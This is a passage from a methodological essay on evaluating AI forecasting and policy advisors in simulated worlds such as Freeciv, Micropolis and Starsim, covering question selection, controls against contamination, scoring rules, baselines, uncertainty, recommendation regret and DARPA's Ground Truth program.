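Lee and colleagues ran into this problem. They chose 750 of 23,241 possible Freeciv questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 5% and 95%, and a constant guess of 50% scored better than all 24 models. For Micropolis, they kept every question in that range, and the average true probability was 28%. The same constant guess scored worse than 23 of the 24 models. For both games, they also made a separate set of questions about events with a probability of at most 5%. On those questions, a constant guess of 5% scored better than every model.

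The Freeciv result alone therefore doesn't show that the models were worse than useless. But selection doesn't explain all of the result, because when Lee and colleagues reweighted the 750 questions to resemble the original pool more closely, always answering 50% still beat every model.

The evaluator can avoid the problem by choosing questions by features the advisor can see, such as the subject and the time horizon. If the evaluator has to choose some questions by true probability, rare and common events should appear in the same prompt, as they did in Freeciv, so that the advisor can't tell which set a question belongs to.

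The same thing can happen with policy effects. If the evaluator keeps only policies with large effects, an advisor that always predicts a large effect will score well.

### Controls

**Comprehension.** An advisor that misreads the report will give bad forecasts even if its judgement is sound. To check for misreading in the earlier test, Lee and colleagues asked 727 questions about turn 60 itself, whose answers were in the reports. Nine leading models made almost no mistakes, so their poor forecasts were probably not due to misreading. However, most of these questions only required finding a number. A harder check would require combining entries, such as by asking how long the Uyghurs were a despotism. The log shows that they became one on turn 21 and fell into anarchy on turn 48, so the answer is 27 turns.

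An advisor may change a forecast merely because someone asks again or mentions a policy. The evaluator can test for this with a placebo, a sentence that should not affect the forecast. Lee and colleagues told models that the game had continued but that no new information was available, then repeated the question. The models' answers moved much less than they did after real news. For policy advice, a better placebo would look like a policy, such as a ministry changing its name. If an advisor predicts fewer infections after the name change, we should reduce the effects it predicts for other policies by a similar amount.

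**No true effect.** Some policies sound effective but achieve nothing, unlike a placebo, which is obviously irrelevant. Lee and colleagues built pairs of Starsim regions, Riverton and Southbay, with no travel between them. An evaluator could vaccinate 90% of Riverton and ask how many infections this prevents in Southbay. The answer is exactly zero, which the advisor can work out from the report. Another example is giving extra money to a Micropolis city, where the treasury has no effect on anything.

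It also helps to include policies that have an effect but don't change the answer. Lee and colleagues asked which of two regions would have more infections after a vaccination campaign in the region that had more to begin with. With 90% coverage, the order reversed in all eight questions, so an advisor could get every one right by assuming that the vaccinated region always ends up with fewer infections. They added eight questions with 10% to 20% coverage, where the vaccinated region still had more infections. An advisor that ignored the vaccine would get these right but the first eight wrong. To do well on both sets, an advisor has to judge how large the effect is. These were among the questions whose answers the researchers computed without a proper saved state, but the design of the questions is sound.

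Some of an advisor's answers must be consistent with each other, whatever the truth is. In the Komi example, the chance of more than 25 cities is 58% if they choose a republic and 38% if they don't, and they choose a republic half the time. The unconditional chance must therefore be the average, 48%. If an advisor answers 58%, 38% and 65%, we can tell without running any replays that it has made a mistake. Lee and colleagues suggested checks of this kind in the earlier paper but had not yet carried them out.

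The rule applies only to natural conditionals. The two interventional answers, 40% for a forced republic and 50% for a forced despotism, average 45%, which is not an error. For interventional questions, the evaluator can instead ask for the outcome with the policy, the outcome without it and the difference. If an advisor says that closing schools lowers the chance of an overflow from 30% to 12%, but elsewhere puts the reduction at 30 points, at least one answer is wrong.

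These questions should go in separate conversations, or the advisor can adjust one answer to fit another. Lee and colleagues asked their Starsim questions one at a time because showing day 40 and day 60 together would have given the models a cue that total infections can't fall. Consistent answers can also be inaccurate. An advisor that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question will pass the averaging test.

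### Keeping the test honest

Once questions and answers are public, later models may learn them in training. Lee and colleagues released theirs so that others could check the results, and measured how much an advisor could gain from such material. For each Freeciv question, they averaged the true probabilities of similar questions in the other seven games. This average had a squared error of 0.074 on the 750 evenly spread questions, while the best of the 24 models had 0.103. An advisor that had memorised old answers could therefore have beaten every model almost without reading the report. The method worked less well in Micropolis, where 17 models beat it.

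The obvious defence is to generate new worlds for each round and keep them private until the advisors have answered, though these worlds still follow the same rules, which a model may remember from its training data. To measure what models knew about Micropolis, Lee and colleagues gave them 206 statements to mark true, false or unknown. A correct answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two, so guessing raised a model's expected score only if it was more than two-thirds sure. Twenty of the statements described features of later SimCity games, such as subways and water pipes, which Micropolis doesn't have. On average, the models marked 16% of these as true, and GPT-5 Mini marked 60%.

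Models that scored higher on the test of Micropolis knowledge also forecast Micropolis better. For events with probabilities between 5% and 95%, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.81, or 0.59 after adjusting for general capability. This doesn't prove remembered facts improved the forecasts, and the test slightly favoured Claude Fable, which drafted the statements and came top. But the correlation is a good reason not to treat a Micropolis score as a pure measure of reasoning.

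Renaming is an easy way to reduce the influence of memory. Freeciv's civilizations have names like American, Chinese and Peruvian, and an advisor might predict that the Americans will behave like the United States. The evaluator can replace these names, and those of technologies and buildings, with invented ones and ask about the same world under both sets of names. If an advisor scores lower with the invented names, it was relying on the original ones.

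An advisor may still recognise a familiar game under unfamiliar names, so a stronger test is to change the rules. Suppose republics normally help trade in Freeciv, and the evaluator makes a version in which they harm it. An advisor that relies on the manual will recommend a republic in both versions, while one that studies the report will notice that trade fell in every civilization that became a republic. The report must contain this evidence for the question to be fair. If no civilization has tried a republic by turn 60, the advisor cannot discover the change.

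The evaluator also needs a rule about tools. The Starsim reports include the program's name and main settings, so an advisor that can run code could simulate the epidemic thousands of times to find the answer. Its score would then measure how well it operates Starsim, a skill of little use to a minister whose country has no exact simulator. Lee and colleagues gave the models only the report and the questions. For a test of policy advice, it seems reasonable to allow a calculator and any model the advisor writes from scratch, since human advisors use both, but to withhold the simulator and the internet, where the answers are published. The evaluator should block access to these rather than tell the advisor not to use them, because compliance is hard to check. Scores with and without the simulator shouldn't appear in the same ranking.

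Lee and colleagues' own proposals address both gaming and *saturation*, when the best advisors all score so well that the test no longer separates them. They suggest creating fresh worlds and questions automatically, varying the simulators' settings, adding new simulators and withholding some of the rules. They also advise keeping old question sets, labelling new ones by version, and checking that scores on the two are comparable. Having the same models answer both sets would be one way to check. The rankings may hold up on new worlds, because when the researchers split their existing worlds into random halves, the rankings from the two halves had an average correlation of 0.94.

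They don't claim that any of this is a guarantee. New seeds prevent an advisor from reusing old answers but don't make the questions harder. Lee and colleagues also recommend simulated worlds for training forecasting models, and a developer following that advice can generate as many Freeciv games as it likes. A model trained on a million of them could do very well on a private game it has never seen, without being any better at judging policies elsewhere. New worlds are a weak defence against that kind of preparation, and an evaluator would do better to use altered rules or a simulator that the developer didn't know would be in the test.

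## Scoring predicted effects

The evaluator can use the replays to check how accurately an advisor predicted the outcome in each arm and how accurately it predicted the difference between the arms. An advisor can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

### Removing the luck of a single outcome

Suppose the true probability that the hospitals overflow is 0.3. One advisor predicts 0.3 and another predicts 0.5. If the evaluator runs the world forward once and the hospitals overflow, their Brier scores are 0.49 and 0.25, so the advisor who gave the correct probability gets the worse score. This happens in 30% of runs.

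Replays remove this luck. If the forecast is f and the true probability is q, the average Brier score over many replays is

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = (f − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term, q(1 − q), is the loss of a forecaster who knows the true probability, so no advisor can avoid it. Subtracting it leaves the *excess Brier score*, (f − q)². In the example, the excess scores are 0 and 0.04, whatever happens in any one run. If each question were scored on a single outcome instead, it would take about 80 independent questions like this one for the average gap between the two advisors' scores to equal its 95% margin of error.

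Lee and colleagues scored forecasts from nine leading models against a single continuation of each Freeciv game. The models' average Brier scores ranged from 0.220 to 0.313. Some of that loss was unavoidable, but nobody could tell how much.

The true probability q is estimated from N replays, and the sampling error adds q(1 − q)/N to the excess Brier score on average. This is at most 0.00025 with 1,000 replays but can be 0.0125 with 20. Every advisor's score worsens by the same amount on average, so the error doesn't favour any of them.

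### Rare events

The excess Brier score works well for events with probabilities between about 5% and 95%. For rarer events, good and bad forecasts get nearly the same score. If an event's probability is at most 5%, any forecast between 0% and 5% has an excess Brier score of at most 0.0025. But a minister may care a great deal whether the risk of a disaster is 1 in 1,000 or 15 in 1,000.

The alternative is a logarithmic score. The advisor loses −log₂ of the probability it gave to what actually happened, measured in bits. That is 1 bit for a probability of 50% and about 4.3 bits for 5%. Subtracting the expected loss of a forecaster who knows the true probability gives the *excess bits*, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

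KL(q‖f) = q log₂(q/f) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − f))

Here are both scores for an event with a true probability of 0.015:

| Forecast | Excess Brier score | Excess bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.039 |
| 0.015 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.0012 | 0.025 |
| 0.30 | 0.0812 | 0.42 |

Lee and colleagues had language models forecast rare events in Micropolis. The events' true probability averaged 0.015, and the models' average forecasts ranged from 0.05 to 0.30. The penalty in bits for a forecast of 0.30 is about 17 times the penalty for 0.05. The forecast of 0.001 has a better excess Brier score than 0.05 because it is closer to the truth in percentage points. But its penalty in bits is larger, because it understates the risk fifteenfold, while 0.05 overstates it by a factor of about three. When the event is a disaster, the ratio between the forecast and the truth usually matters more than the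 difference in percentage points.

An advisor who says something is impossible would lose infinitely many bits if it happened. Lee and colleagues therefore treat any forecast below 0.001 as 0.001, and any above 0.999 as 0.999. An evaluator who does this should announce it in advance, because "impossible" then gets the same penalty as "one in a thousand".

Evaluators should not score only the runs in which the disaster happened, because an advisor who always predicts disaster would score best. Lee and colleagues avoid this by choosing rare events by their true probability before looking at any particular outcome.

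### Quantities

For a quantity such as the number of new infections, the advisor gives several percentiles, usually the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th. The evaluator scores each with a *pinball loss*, which penalises overestimates and underestimates differently, except at the median. Suppose the advisor's 90th percentile is 600 infections. If the outcome is 700, the loss is 0.9 × 100 = 90. If it is 500, the loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10. Because underestimates are penalised nine times as heavily as overestimates, the advisor minimises its average loss by giving the number that outcomes exceed 10% of the time.

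Averaging the five losses and doubling the result approximates the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), which has the same units as the quantity being predicted. If an advisor gives the same number for all five percentiles, the score is the distance between that number and the outcome. To get the *excess CRPS*, the evaluator averages the score over the replays and subtracts the unavoidable loss, which is the average score the replays' own percentiles would have received. In the slowest Starsim epidemic, the unavoidable loss for new infections by day 60 was 45 people without a vaccine and 29 with half the population vaccinated.

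Scores in different units can't be averaged directly, so evaluators divide them by a typical range. The choice of range can change the conclusion. Lee and colleagues divided by 200 people for day 40 and 300 for day 60. On the vaccination questions, the models' average excess rose from 153 people at day 40 to 191 at day 60, but the scaled score fell from about 0.77 to 0.64. Publishing the scores in their original units as well is safest.

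Five percentiles also reveal little about extremes. If an epidemic has a 2% chance of infecting almost everyone, an advisor can give all five percentiles correctly without accounting for that risk. The evaluator should ask about that outcome in a separate yes-or-no question and score the answer in excess bits.

### Accurate levels can give the wrong effect

All three scores measure accuracy about levels, meaning the outcome in one arm. A minister who is choosing a policy needs to know the difference between arms. Suppose a policy raises the probability of containing an outbreak from 0.40 to 0.55, and two advisors forecast both arms:

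| | Without the policy | With the policy | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.40 | 0.55 | +0.15 |
| Advisor A | 0.60 | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| Advisor B | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| A's excess Brier score | 0.04 | 0.04 | |
| B's excess Brier score | 0.0049 | 0.0064 | |

B scores much better than A in both arms, but its advice to the minister is that the policy makes no difference. A is too optimistic about the outbreak but gets the policy's effect exactly right.

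The *effect error* is the predicted change minus the true change, so it is 0 for A and −0.15 for B. A was 0.20 too high in both arms, and the two errors cancel when we subtract. B was 0.07 too high in one arm and 0.08 too low in the other, and these errors add up. The average excess Brier score of the two arms is always

(average error)² + (effect error)²/4

For A, this is 0.20² + 0 = 0.04. For B, it is 0.005² + 0.15²/4 ≈ 0.0057. Missing the policy's entire effect therefore added no more to B's total than being 0.075 too high in both arms would have. Perfect forecasts of both arms imply a perfect forecast of the effect, but nearly perfect ones may not be accurate enough. An advisor that is within 5 points in each arm can be wrong about the effect by as much as 10 points, which is larger than the effect of many policies.

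Neither zero average error nor perfect calibration guarantees that a model predicts effects correctly. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives an example in which a language model's predictions are slightly too high for one group and too low for another by the same amount. The errors average zero, but the estimated difference between the groups is off by twice that amount. *2-Step Agent* (2026) constructs two situations in which the same predictor is perfectly calibrated, although the treatment helps in one and harms in the other.

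A model can predict outcome levels well and still estimate a policy's effect poorly, because most of the variation in outcomes usually has nothing to do with the policy. In simulations for *Prediction decomposition for causal analysis* (2026), people differed from each other much more than the treatment changed them. A model could predict outcomes well by learning who tended to do well, and some models that were far worse at predicting outcomes were better at estimating the treatment's effect.

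The same thing happens with real data. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or none. Three small language models predicted each person's beliefs, support for climate policies and willingness to do a tedious task that paid for planting trees. On a 100-point scale, their predictions for individuals were wrong by 24 to 26 points on average, compared with 23 to 24 for ordinary regressions. But their estimates of the treatments' effects were wrong by about 9 points, compared with 4.3 to 4.4 for the regressions.

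Li and Ji also showed that choosing a prompt for its accuracy on levels can make an advisor's predicted effects worse. They compared prompts using people who had received no treatment, as a developer would before knowing any effects. The prompt with the most accurate levels, which gave the model real answers from six similar people, increased the effect error in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions about the tree-planting task, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A prompt that asked the model to reason from people's values to their behaviour reduced the effect error in eight of the nine, but a developer who checked only levels would not reliably have chosen it. The models were small and are now old, so newer ones may make smaller errors, but developers still couldn't use data from untreated people alone to check whether a prompt gets effects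 right.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their vaccination scores mix skill at predicting the epidemic with skill at predicting the vaccine's effect. They also asked each model about the same epidemics without a vaccine, so an evaluator could subtract one answer from the other and score the difference. For quantities, the evaluator should use the same statistic throughout, for example by comparing the change in the model's median with the change in the true median.

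An advisor's forecast can improve after it hears about a policy even if it misjudges the policy's effect, so checking for improvement is not enough. Suppose the true probability of an outcome is 0.30 with or without the policy. The advisor first forecasts 0.50, then 0.35 after hearing about the policy. Its excess Brier score improves from 0.04 to 0.0025, though it has predicted a 15-point effect for a policy that has none. Lee and colleagues point out the same problem in their Freeciv questions about revealed facts, where a model could improve its score by correcting a bad initial forecast rather than by understanding the revealed fact.

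### Direction and size

A minister deciding whether to adopt a policy mainly needs to know the direction of its effect, but also needs to know the size when weighing the policy against its cost. An evaluator should report the two separately because advisors can be much better at predicting one than the other. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, had GPT-4o play the participants in three foreign-policy experiments. When the participants made decisions in groups, the simulated and human effects had the same direction in five of six comparisons, but the simulated effects could still be the wrong size.

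Zhu and colleagues classify the direction of each effect as positive, negative or no clear signal, based on statistical significance. Three classes are better than two because some policies do nothing. But significance is a poor criterion in a simulator, where an evaluator can make even a tiny effect significant by running more replays. It makes more sense to set in advance the smallest change that would matter to a minister, such as 2 percentage points, and count anything smaller as no material change.

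Scoring only the direction of a predicted effect gives the same score to an advisor who predicts a 1-point gain and one who predicts a 30-point gain. If most policies in the test help, an advisor can also score well by always predicting a gain.

To score the size of predicted effects, the evaluator can average the errors in two ways. The signed average shows whether an advisor systematically exaggerates or understates effects, but an advisor that is 10 points too high on half of the policies and 10 points too low on the rest will average zero. The average of the absolute errors shows how large the errors typically are, but it can rank an advisor that gets the direction wrong above one that gets it right. If a policy's true effect is +5 points, a prediction of −1 has a smaller error (6 points) than a prediction of +12 (7 points), yet a minister who believed it would reject a good policy.

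Some researchers report the correlation between predicted and true effects, which doesn't measure whether the predictions are the right size. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, found a correlation of 0.85 between GPT-4's predictions and 476 real experimental effects. That is good evidence that the model could distinguish stronger treatments from weaker ones. But suppose three policies have true effects of 2, 4 and 6 points, and an advisor predicts 6, 12 and 18. The correlation is 1, but the average error is 8 points, compared with 4 for an advisor who predicted no effect for any of them.

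Predicting no effect is an even better strategy when most policies do little. Suppose nine of ten policies do nothing and the tenth lowers the chance of a hospital overflow by 18 points. Advisor C predicts no effect for all ten. Advisor D is exactly right about the policy that works but predicts a 3-point change for each of the others.

| | Advisor C | Advisor D |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute effect error | 1.8 points | 2.7 points |
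| Correct direction, with 2 points as the smallest change that matters | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Error on the policy that works | 18 points | 0 |

C scores best on both overall measures but gives the minister no information. D's nine false alarms are a fault, since each might lead to a useless policy, but only D found the policy that prevents overflows. The evaluator should therefore report errors separately for policies that have a material effect and for those that don't. This matters in practice because 174 of the 400 pairs of questions and revealed facts that Lee and colleagues used in Freeciv had an estimated change in probability of less than 3 points.

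Predicted effects on rare events need to be scored as ratios as well as differences. If a policy cuts the risk of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%, an advisor who predicts no effect is wrong by only 0.5 percentage points. An advisor who predicts a fall from 10% to 5% is wrong by 4.5 points, even though only this advisor correctly predicts that the policy halves the risk.

### Baselines an advisor should beat

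An effect error of 200 infections could be good or bad, depending on how hard the question was. An excess score of zero is also not always realistic, because the world report leaves out part of the saved state. An advisor's score should therefore be compared with the scores of simple methods that anyone could use.

For levels, one such method is the *base rate*, the average true probability of the same question in other worlds. The average should leave out the world that the question is about. When Lee and colleagues included it in Micropolis, the base rate's score improved from 0.071 to 0.065 because the average then contained part of the answer. For quantities, they added the typical change in other worlds to the current value. In Micropolis, 11 of the 24 models beat this baseline, while 23 beat a forecast of no change, so an evaluator can make almost any advisor look good by choosing a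 weak baseline.

The simplest baseline for effects is a prediction of no effect, whose error on each policy is the size of the true effect. Lee and colleagues used a different version, which forecast the vaccinated epidemics from unvaccinated epidemics in other worlds and had a scaled excess CRPS of 2.86. A forecaster who knew exactly how each epidemic would go without a vaccine, and ignored the vaccine, would have scored 5.37. The less informed forecast did better only because some of the other epidemics were smaller, and so closer to the vaccinated results. Beating a baseline of this kind is therefore weak evidence that an advisor understands the vaccine.

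A more demanding baseline is the average effect of the same policy in other worlds. Vaccinating half the population lowered median new infections up to day 40 by 1,281, 1,881, 1,253 and 416 in the four Starsim epidemics, from slowest to fastest. Predicting no effect is wrong by 1,208 on average, while predicting the average effect in the other three epidemics is wrong by 528. But in the fastest epidemic, where the vaccine came too late for most people, the average of the other three is 1,056 too high. An advisor who reads the report carefully can predict that effect much more accurately.

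The evaluator should also include a simple model from the relevant field. For an epidemic, the standard choice is the SIR model, which divides people into susceptible, infectious and recovered. If S people are susceptible and I are infectious in a population of N, the number of new infections per day is βSI/N, where β is the number of daily contacts times the chance of transmission at each. In the slowest epidemic, β is 6 × 0.03 = 0.18, and on day 20 there are 4,569 susceptible and 327 infectious people. The model predicts about 54 new infections the next day. An infection lasts ten days on average, so only about 33 people recover that day and the epidemic grows.

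Lee and colleagues used this model only for epidemics without a vaccine, but it is easy to extend. Half of the susceptible people move to a vaccinated group with 5% of the normal risk. The predicted number of new infections on the next day falls to about 28, fewer than the number of recoveries, so the epidemic begins to shrink. Running the equations to day 40 with and without the vaccinated group gives these results:

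| Infections prevented by day 40 | Slowest epidemic | Second slowest |
|---|---|---|
| True reduction in the median | 1,281 | 1,881 |
| No effect | 0 | 0 |
| Average effect in the other three epidemics | 1,183 | 983 |
| SIR model with a vaccinated group | about 1,060 | about 1,670 |

Using only numbers from the world report, the SIR model is off by a little over 200 infections in both epidemics. In the slower one, it predicts too few infections without the vaccine and slightly too many with it, so both errors make the vaccine's predicted effect too small. An advisor that can't match the SIR model adds nothing to a calculation that a ministry could do on a laptop. In fields without a standard model, such as the politics of a Freeciv alliance, the average effect in other worlds may be the best baseline available.

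### Uncertainty

A test with hundreds of questions can contain far less evidence than it seems to. If an advisor misjudges how infectious a disease is, its answers about day 40, day 60 and every level of vaccination in that world will probably all be wrong. More replays make the estimates of the true answers more precise but don't add new worlds. Lee and colleagues' test contains 27 worlds: 15 cities, eight Freeciv games and four epidemics.

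If N answers in a group have an average correlation of ρ, they contain as much information as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent answers. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies this formula to language models that rated the same item ten times. In one set of tests, the ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Questions about one world are usually less alike than that, but there are many more of them. The 750 Freeciv questions with probabilities between 5% and 95% come to about 94 per game. If the errors within a game had a correlation of only 0.1, each game would provide the equivalent of about nine independent questions, or 73 in total. The true margin of error would then be about three times as large as one calculated from 750 independent questions. Asking more questions about the same eight games could never raise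 the total above 80.

Underestimates of this size occur in practice. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing language models, cites research in which accounting for grouping more than tripled the standard errors. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations understate standard errors by 40% to 60%.

The remedy is to resample whole worlds. With eight worlds, the evaluator draws eight at random, allowing repeats, and includes all of a world's questions each time it comes up. They then calculate the advisor's average score, repeat the procedure thousands of times, and take the range containing the middle 95% of the averages.

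In Lee and colleagues' results, the models' forecasts on the Freeciv questions about revealed facts became slightly worse after the news, with an average change of −0.002. Resampling only the replays gave a 95% interval from −0.004 to just below zero, which makes it look certain that the news made the forecasts worse. Resampling the eight games gave an interval from −0.016 to 0.009, so in other games the news might well have helped. Even that interval is rough, because eight games is a small sample. The four epidemics allow only 35 distinct resamples, so the method is barely usable for them. An evaluator with limited resources should therefore add worlds before questions.

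To compare two advisors, the evaluator should give them the same questions and subtract one score from the other in each world. Suppose advisor E has average errors of 2, 10 and 30 points in three worlds, and advisor F has 3, 12 and 33. Both advisors' errors vary widely because some worlds are harder than others, but E's are 1 to 3 points lower in every world. The evaluator then resamples these differences rather than the separate scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing scores like this can let controlled comparisons detect differences several times smaller, particularly if the evaluator also asks each question several times and averages the answers.

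### A reporting template

An evaluator can put the main results on one page. The page should include how missing answers were handled, since this can vary even within one study. Lee and colleagues counted a missing forecast as 0.5 in the main Freeciv questions but left it out in Micropolis.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Test | Number of worlds, questions and replays per arm, and how the evaluator chose the questions |
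| Levels in each arm | Excess Brier score for probabilities from 5% to 95%, excess bits for rarer or nearly certain events, and excess CRPS in original units |
| Direction of effects | Number of increases, decreases and immaterial changes that the advisor classified correctly, with the threshold |
| Size of effects | Average effect error with signs and without, plus ratios for rare events |
| Policies with and without a material effect | Direction and size results for each group |
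| Baselines | The same scores for the base rate, no effect, the average effect in other worlds and a simple model from the field |
| Uncertainty | 95% intervals from resampling whole worlds, including for differences between advisors |
| Missing answers | How many there were and how the evaluator scored them |

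## Scoring recommendations by carrying them out

An evaluator can ask an advisor what to do, rather than what would happen, then carry out the advice in a copy of the simulated world and see how well it works. This is closer to what a minister wants from an advisor, and the advisor doesn't have to give any probabilities.

### Regret

*Regret* is how much worse the recommended policy does than the best available one. Take the policy in the last section that raises the probability of containing an outbreak from 0.40 to 0.55. Suppose the minister thinks its cost is as bad as a 0.10 drop in the chance of containment. The policy is then worth 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45, compared with 0.40 for doing nothing. An advisor who recommends it has a regret of zero, and one who advises against it has a regret of 0.05.

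The advisor should recommend the policy if its effect is larger than its cost. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) gives a formula for choices with a threshold like this one. Regret is zero if the advisor chooses correctly, and otherwise it is the distance between the true value and the threshold, here 0.15 − 0.10. The size of the advisor's error matters only if it changes the choice:

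| Predicted effect | Effect error | Recommendation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.50 | +0.35 | Adopt | 0 |
| +0.15 | 0 | Adopt | 0 |
| +0.09 | −0.06 | Do not adopt | 0.05 |
| 0 | −0.15 | Do not adopt | 0.05 |

A prediction of +0.09 is nearly right and one of +0.50 is badly wrong, but only the advisor who predicts +0.50 gives the right advice. Similarly, Advisor B in the last section forecast both arms much more accurately than Advisor A, but B would advise against this policy and A would recommend it.

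The same thing happens with real forecasts. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) compared a machine-learning weather model with a conventional one on several decisions that depend on the weather. Some differences between the models showed up only in the decisions, and the models' ranking could change even between similar tasks.

An advisor can also make a good forecast and fail to act on it. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) divides a model's regret into the loss from wrong beliefs and the loss from choosing badly given those beliefs. On simple statistical tasks, leading models that reasoned before answering made neither kind of mistake. As the evidence became harder to interpret, their regret came mainly from wrong beliefs. Models that already chose badly on the simple tasks lost more from their choices than from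 their beliefs.

An evaluator can separate prediction errors from decision errors by asking for the predicted effect as well as the recommendation. An advisor who correctly predicts an effect of +0.15, but rejects the policy when 0.10 would justify it, has made a decision error. The two errors can also cancel out. An advisor who wrongly predicts that the same policy has no effect, but recommends it anyway, has zero regret.

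### Running the comparison

One run of each option is not enough to score a recommendation, just as it is not enough to measure an effect. In the outbreak example, the policy looks worth its cost only if the outbreak is contained with it and not contained without it. This happens in 0.55 × 0.60 = 33% of independent pairs of runs, so a single pair would usually make the right advice look wrong. With 1,000 independent replays per option, the right option comes out ahead about 99% of the time.

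Comparing many options can also overstate an advisor's regret. Suppose 20 policies all have a 50% chance of success, and the evaluator runs each 1,000 times. By luck, the best-looking policy will seem about 3 percentage points better than it is, so an advisor who recommends any of the others will appear to have a regret of about 3 points when the true regret is zero. The evaluator can avoid this by picking the best policy with one set of replays and measuring its value with another.

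An evaluator should also check how well an advisor would do by always giving the same advice. *JUBILEE* (2026) describes a simulated debt-collection business in which one policy, SMS, was the best in all 190 runs. An advisor that recommended SMS every time would have had zero regret without reading anything. This is another reason to include worlds where closing the schools works and worlds where it doesn't.

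Regret also depends on which options count as available. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) measures regret against the best policy in a set that the researchers define in advance. If the advisor can propose anything, the best possible result is unknown, so the evaluator has to use the best result found so far. If a later advisor beats that result, every other advisor's regret goes up.

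The question must also state how to weigh costs against benefits. Otherwise an advisor that puts the policy's cost at 0.20 will advise against the policy and lose marks for having different values from the evaluator, even if it predicted the effect exactly.

### The Ground Truth program

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tested whether social scientists could recommend policies for societies whose rules they didn't know. Naugle, Russell and colleagues (2022), in *The Ground Truth program*, explain how it worked. Four teams each built a simulated society:

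- Urban life, in which people commute, eat, make friends and catch diseases.
- Financial governance, in which groups compete for income and regions hold elections.
- Disaster response, in which people decide what to do about a hurricane.
- Geopolitical conflict, in which a state faces an insurgency, food shortages and popular unrest.

Two research teams, from the University of Chicago and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, studied all four societies. They could ask for surveys, interviews and experiments on the simulated people. Every request went through evaluators at Sandia National Laboratories, who made sure that the builders didn't reveal the rules. There were three rounds over 21 months, and in each round the teams took three tests on each society:

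| Test | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | Draw a diagram of the society's variables and which of them affect which others | The share of the variables and links in the diagram that were real, and the share of the real ones that the team found |
| Predict | Answer questions such as how popularity would change if the richest 10% lost $500 | The share of answers within an acceptable range |
| Prescribe | Recommend actions, such as how to divide aid between regions to minimise hurricane casualties | The share of recommendations whose results were acceptable |

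For the prescribe test, the builders carried out each recommendation in their simulation and compared the result with the result of no action and the best result they could find. Some questions were scored by how much of the gap between those two results the recommendation closed. If a hurricane caused 1,000 casualties without action and 600 under the best known plan, a plan with 700 casualties would close 75% of the gap. Its regret, the difference from the best known plan, would be 100 casualties.

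Naugle, Krofcheck and colleagues (2022), in *What can simulation test beds teach us about social science?*, published the results. Each cell below gives Chicago's score and then Johns Hopkins's:

| Society | Round | True causal links found | Acceptable predictions | Acceptable prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban life | 1 | 4%, 4% | 17%, 33% | 25%, 25% |
| | 2 | 12%, 11% | 35%, 4% | 100%, 100% |
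| | 3 | 17%, 15% | 32%, 28% | 100%, 100% |
| Financial governance | 1 | 2%, 14% | 14%, 14% | 67%, 67% |
| | 2 | 10%, 9% | 11%, 20% | 50%, 33% |
| | 3 | 15%, 15% | 50%, 75% | 33%, 83% |
| Disaster response | 1 | 13%, 6% | 25%, 25% | 87%, 77% |
| | 2 | 17%, 24% | 13%, 13% | 40%, 40% |
| | 3 | 7%, 16% | 44%, 31% | 83%, 66% |
| Geopolitical conflict | 1 | 0%, 27% | No result | No result |
| | 2 | 0%, 15% | No result | No result |
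| | 3 | 11%, 13% | No result | No result |

Neither team found more than 27% of the true causal links. Between 4% and 75% of their predictions were acceptable, as were between 25% and 100% of their prescriptions. In the second round of urban life, only 4% of the Johns Hopkins team's predictions were acceptable, but all of its prescriptions were. In financial governance, the share of the Chicago team's predictions that were acceptable rose from 14% to 50% between the first and third rounds, while the share of acceptable prescriptions fell from 67% to 33%.

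These percentages don't show that recommending is easier than predicting, because the two tasks had different standards for an acceptable answer. The standard for prescriptions may also have been quite low. In a presentation of the results, Naugle (2020) described the prescription score as the share of prescriptions that moved the outcome in the desired direction. By that standard, a plan that saved one person from the hurricane would pass even if another plan would have saved hundreds.

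One task shows how a team could find a good policy without understanding the society. *Does big data serve policy?* (Graziul, Belikov et al., 2022) describes how the Chicago team had to pick the 200 people in urban life who would form the most friendships if everyone else disappeared for 30 days. A random group averaged 5.05 friends each. The team could try out four groups before its final choice. Three groups chosen with ideas from social theory, matching and geography averaged between 5.87 and 6.36. The fourth, made up of people who lived close together near popular homes, averaged 15.04.

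The team then adjusted this approach after seeing a similar idea in an online competition it had organised. The final group averaged 14.10 friends per person, nearly three times the random figure but slightly below the team's earlier attempt. Its regret was therefore about 0.94 compared with the best group the team had already found, though the difference may have been due to chance.

The team had misunderstood other parts of this society. It took a variable called "has Child" to mean that families existed, but it only raised a person's expenses. The team also never discovered the process that governed eating, which was crucial to how disease spread in the third round. Even so, its third-round prescriptions for urban life all passed. Graziul and colleagues say these prescriptions were based on little more than logic and rough estimates of how well each type of action worked. The team could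 choose between actions without understanding the whole society, as long as it knew which action worked best.

### What made the teams do better or worse

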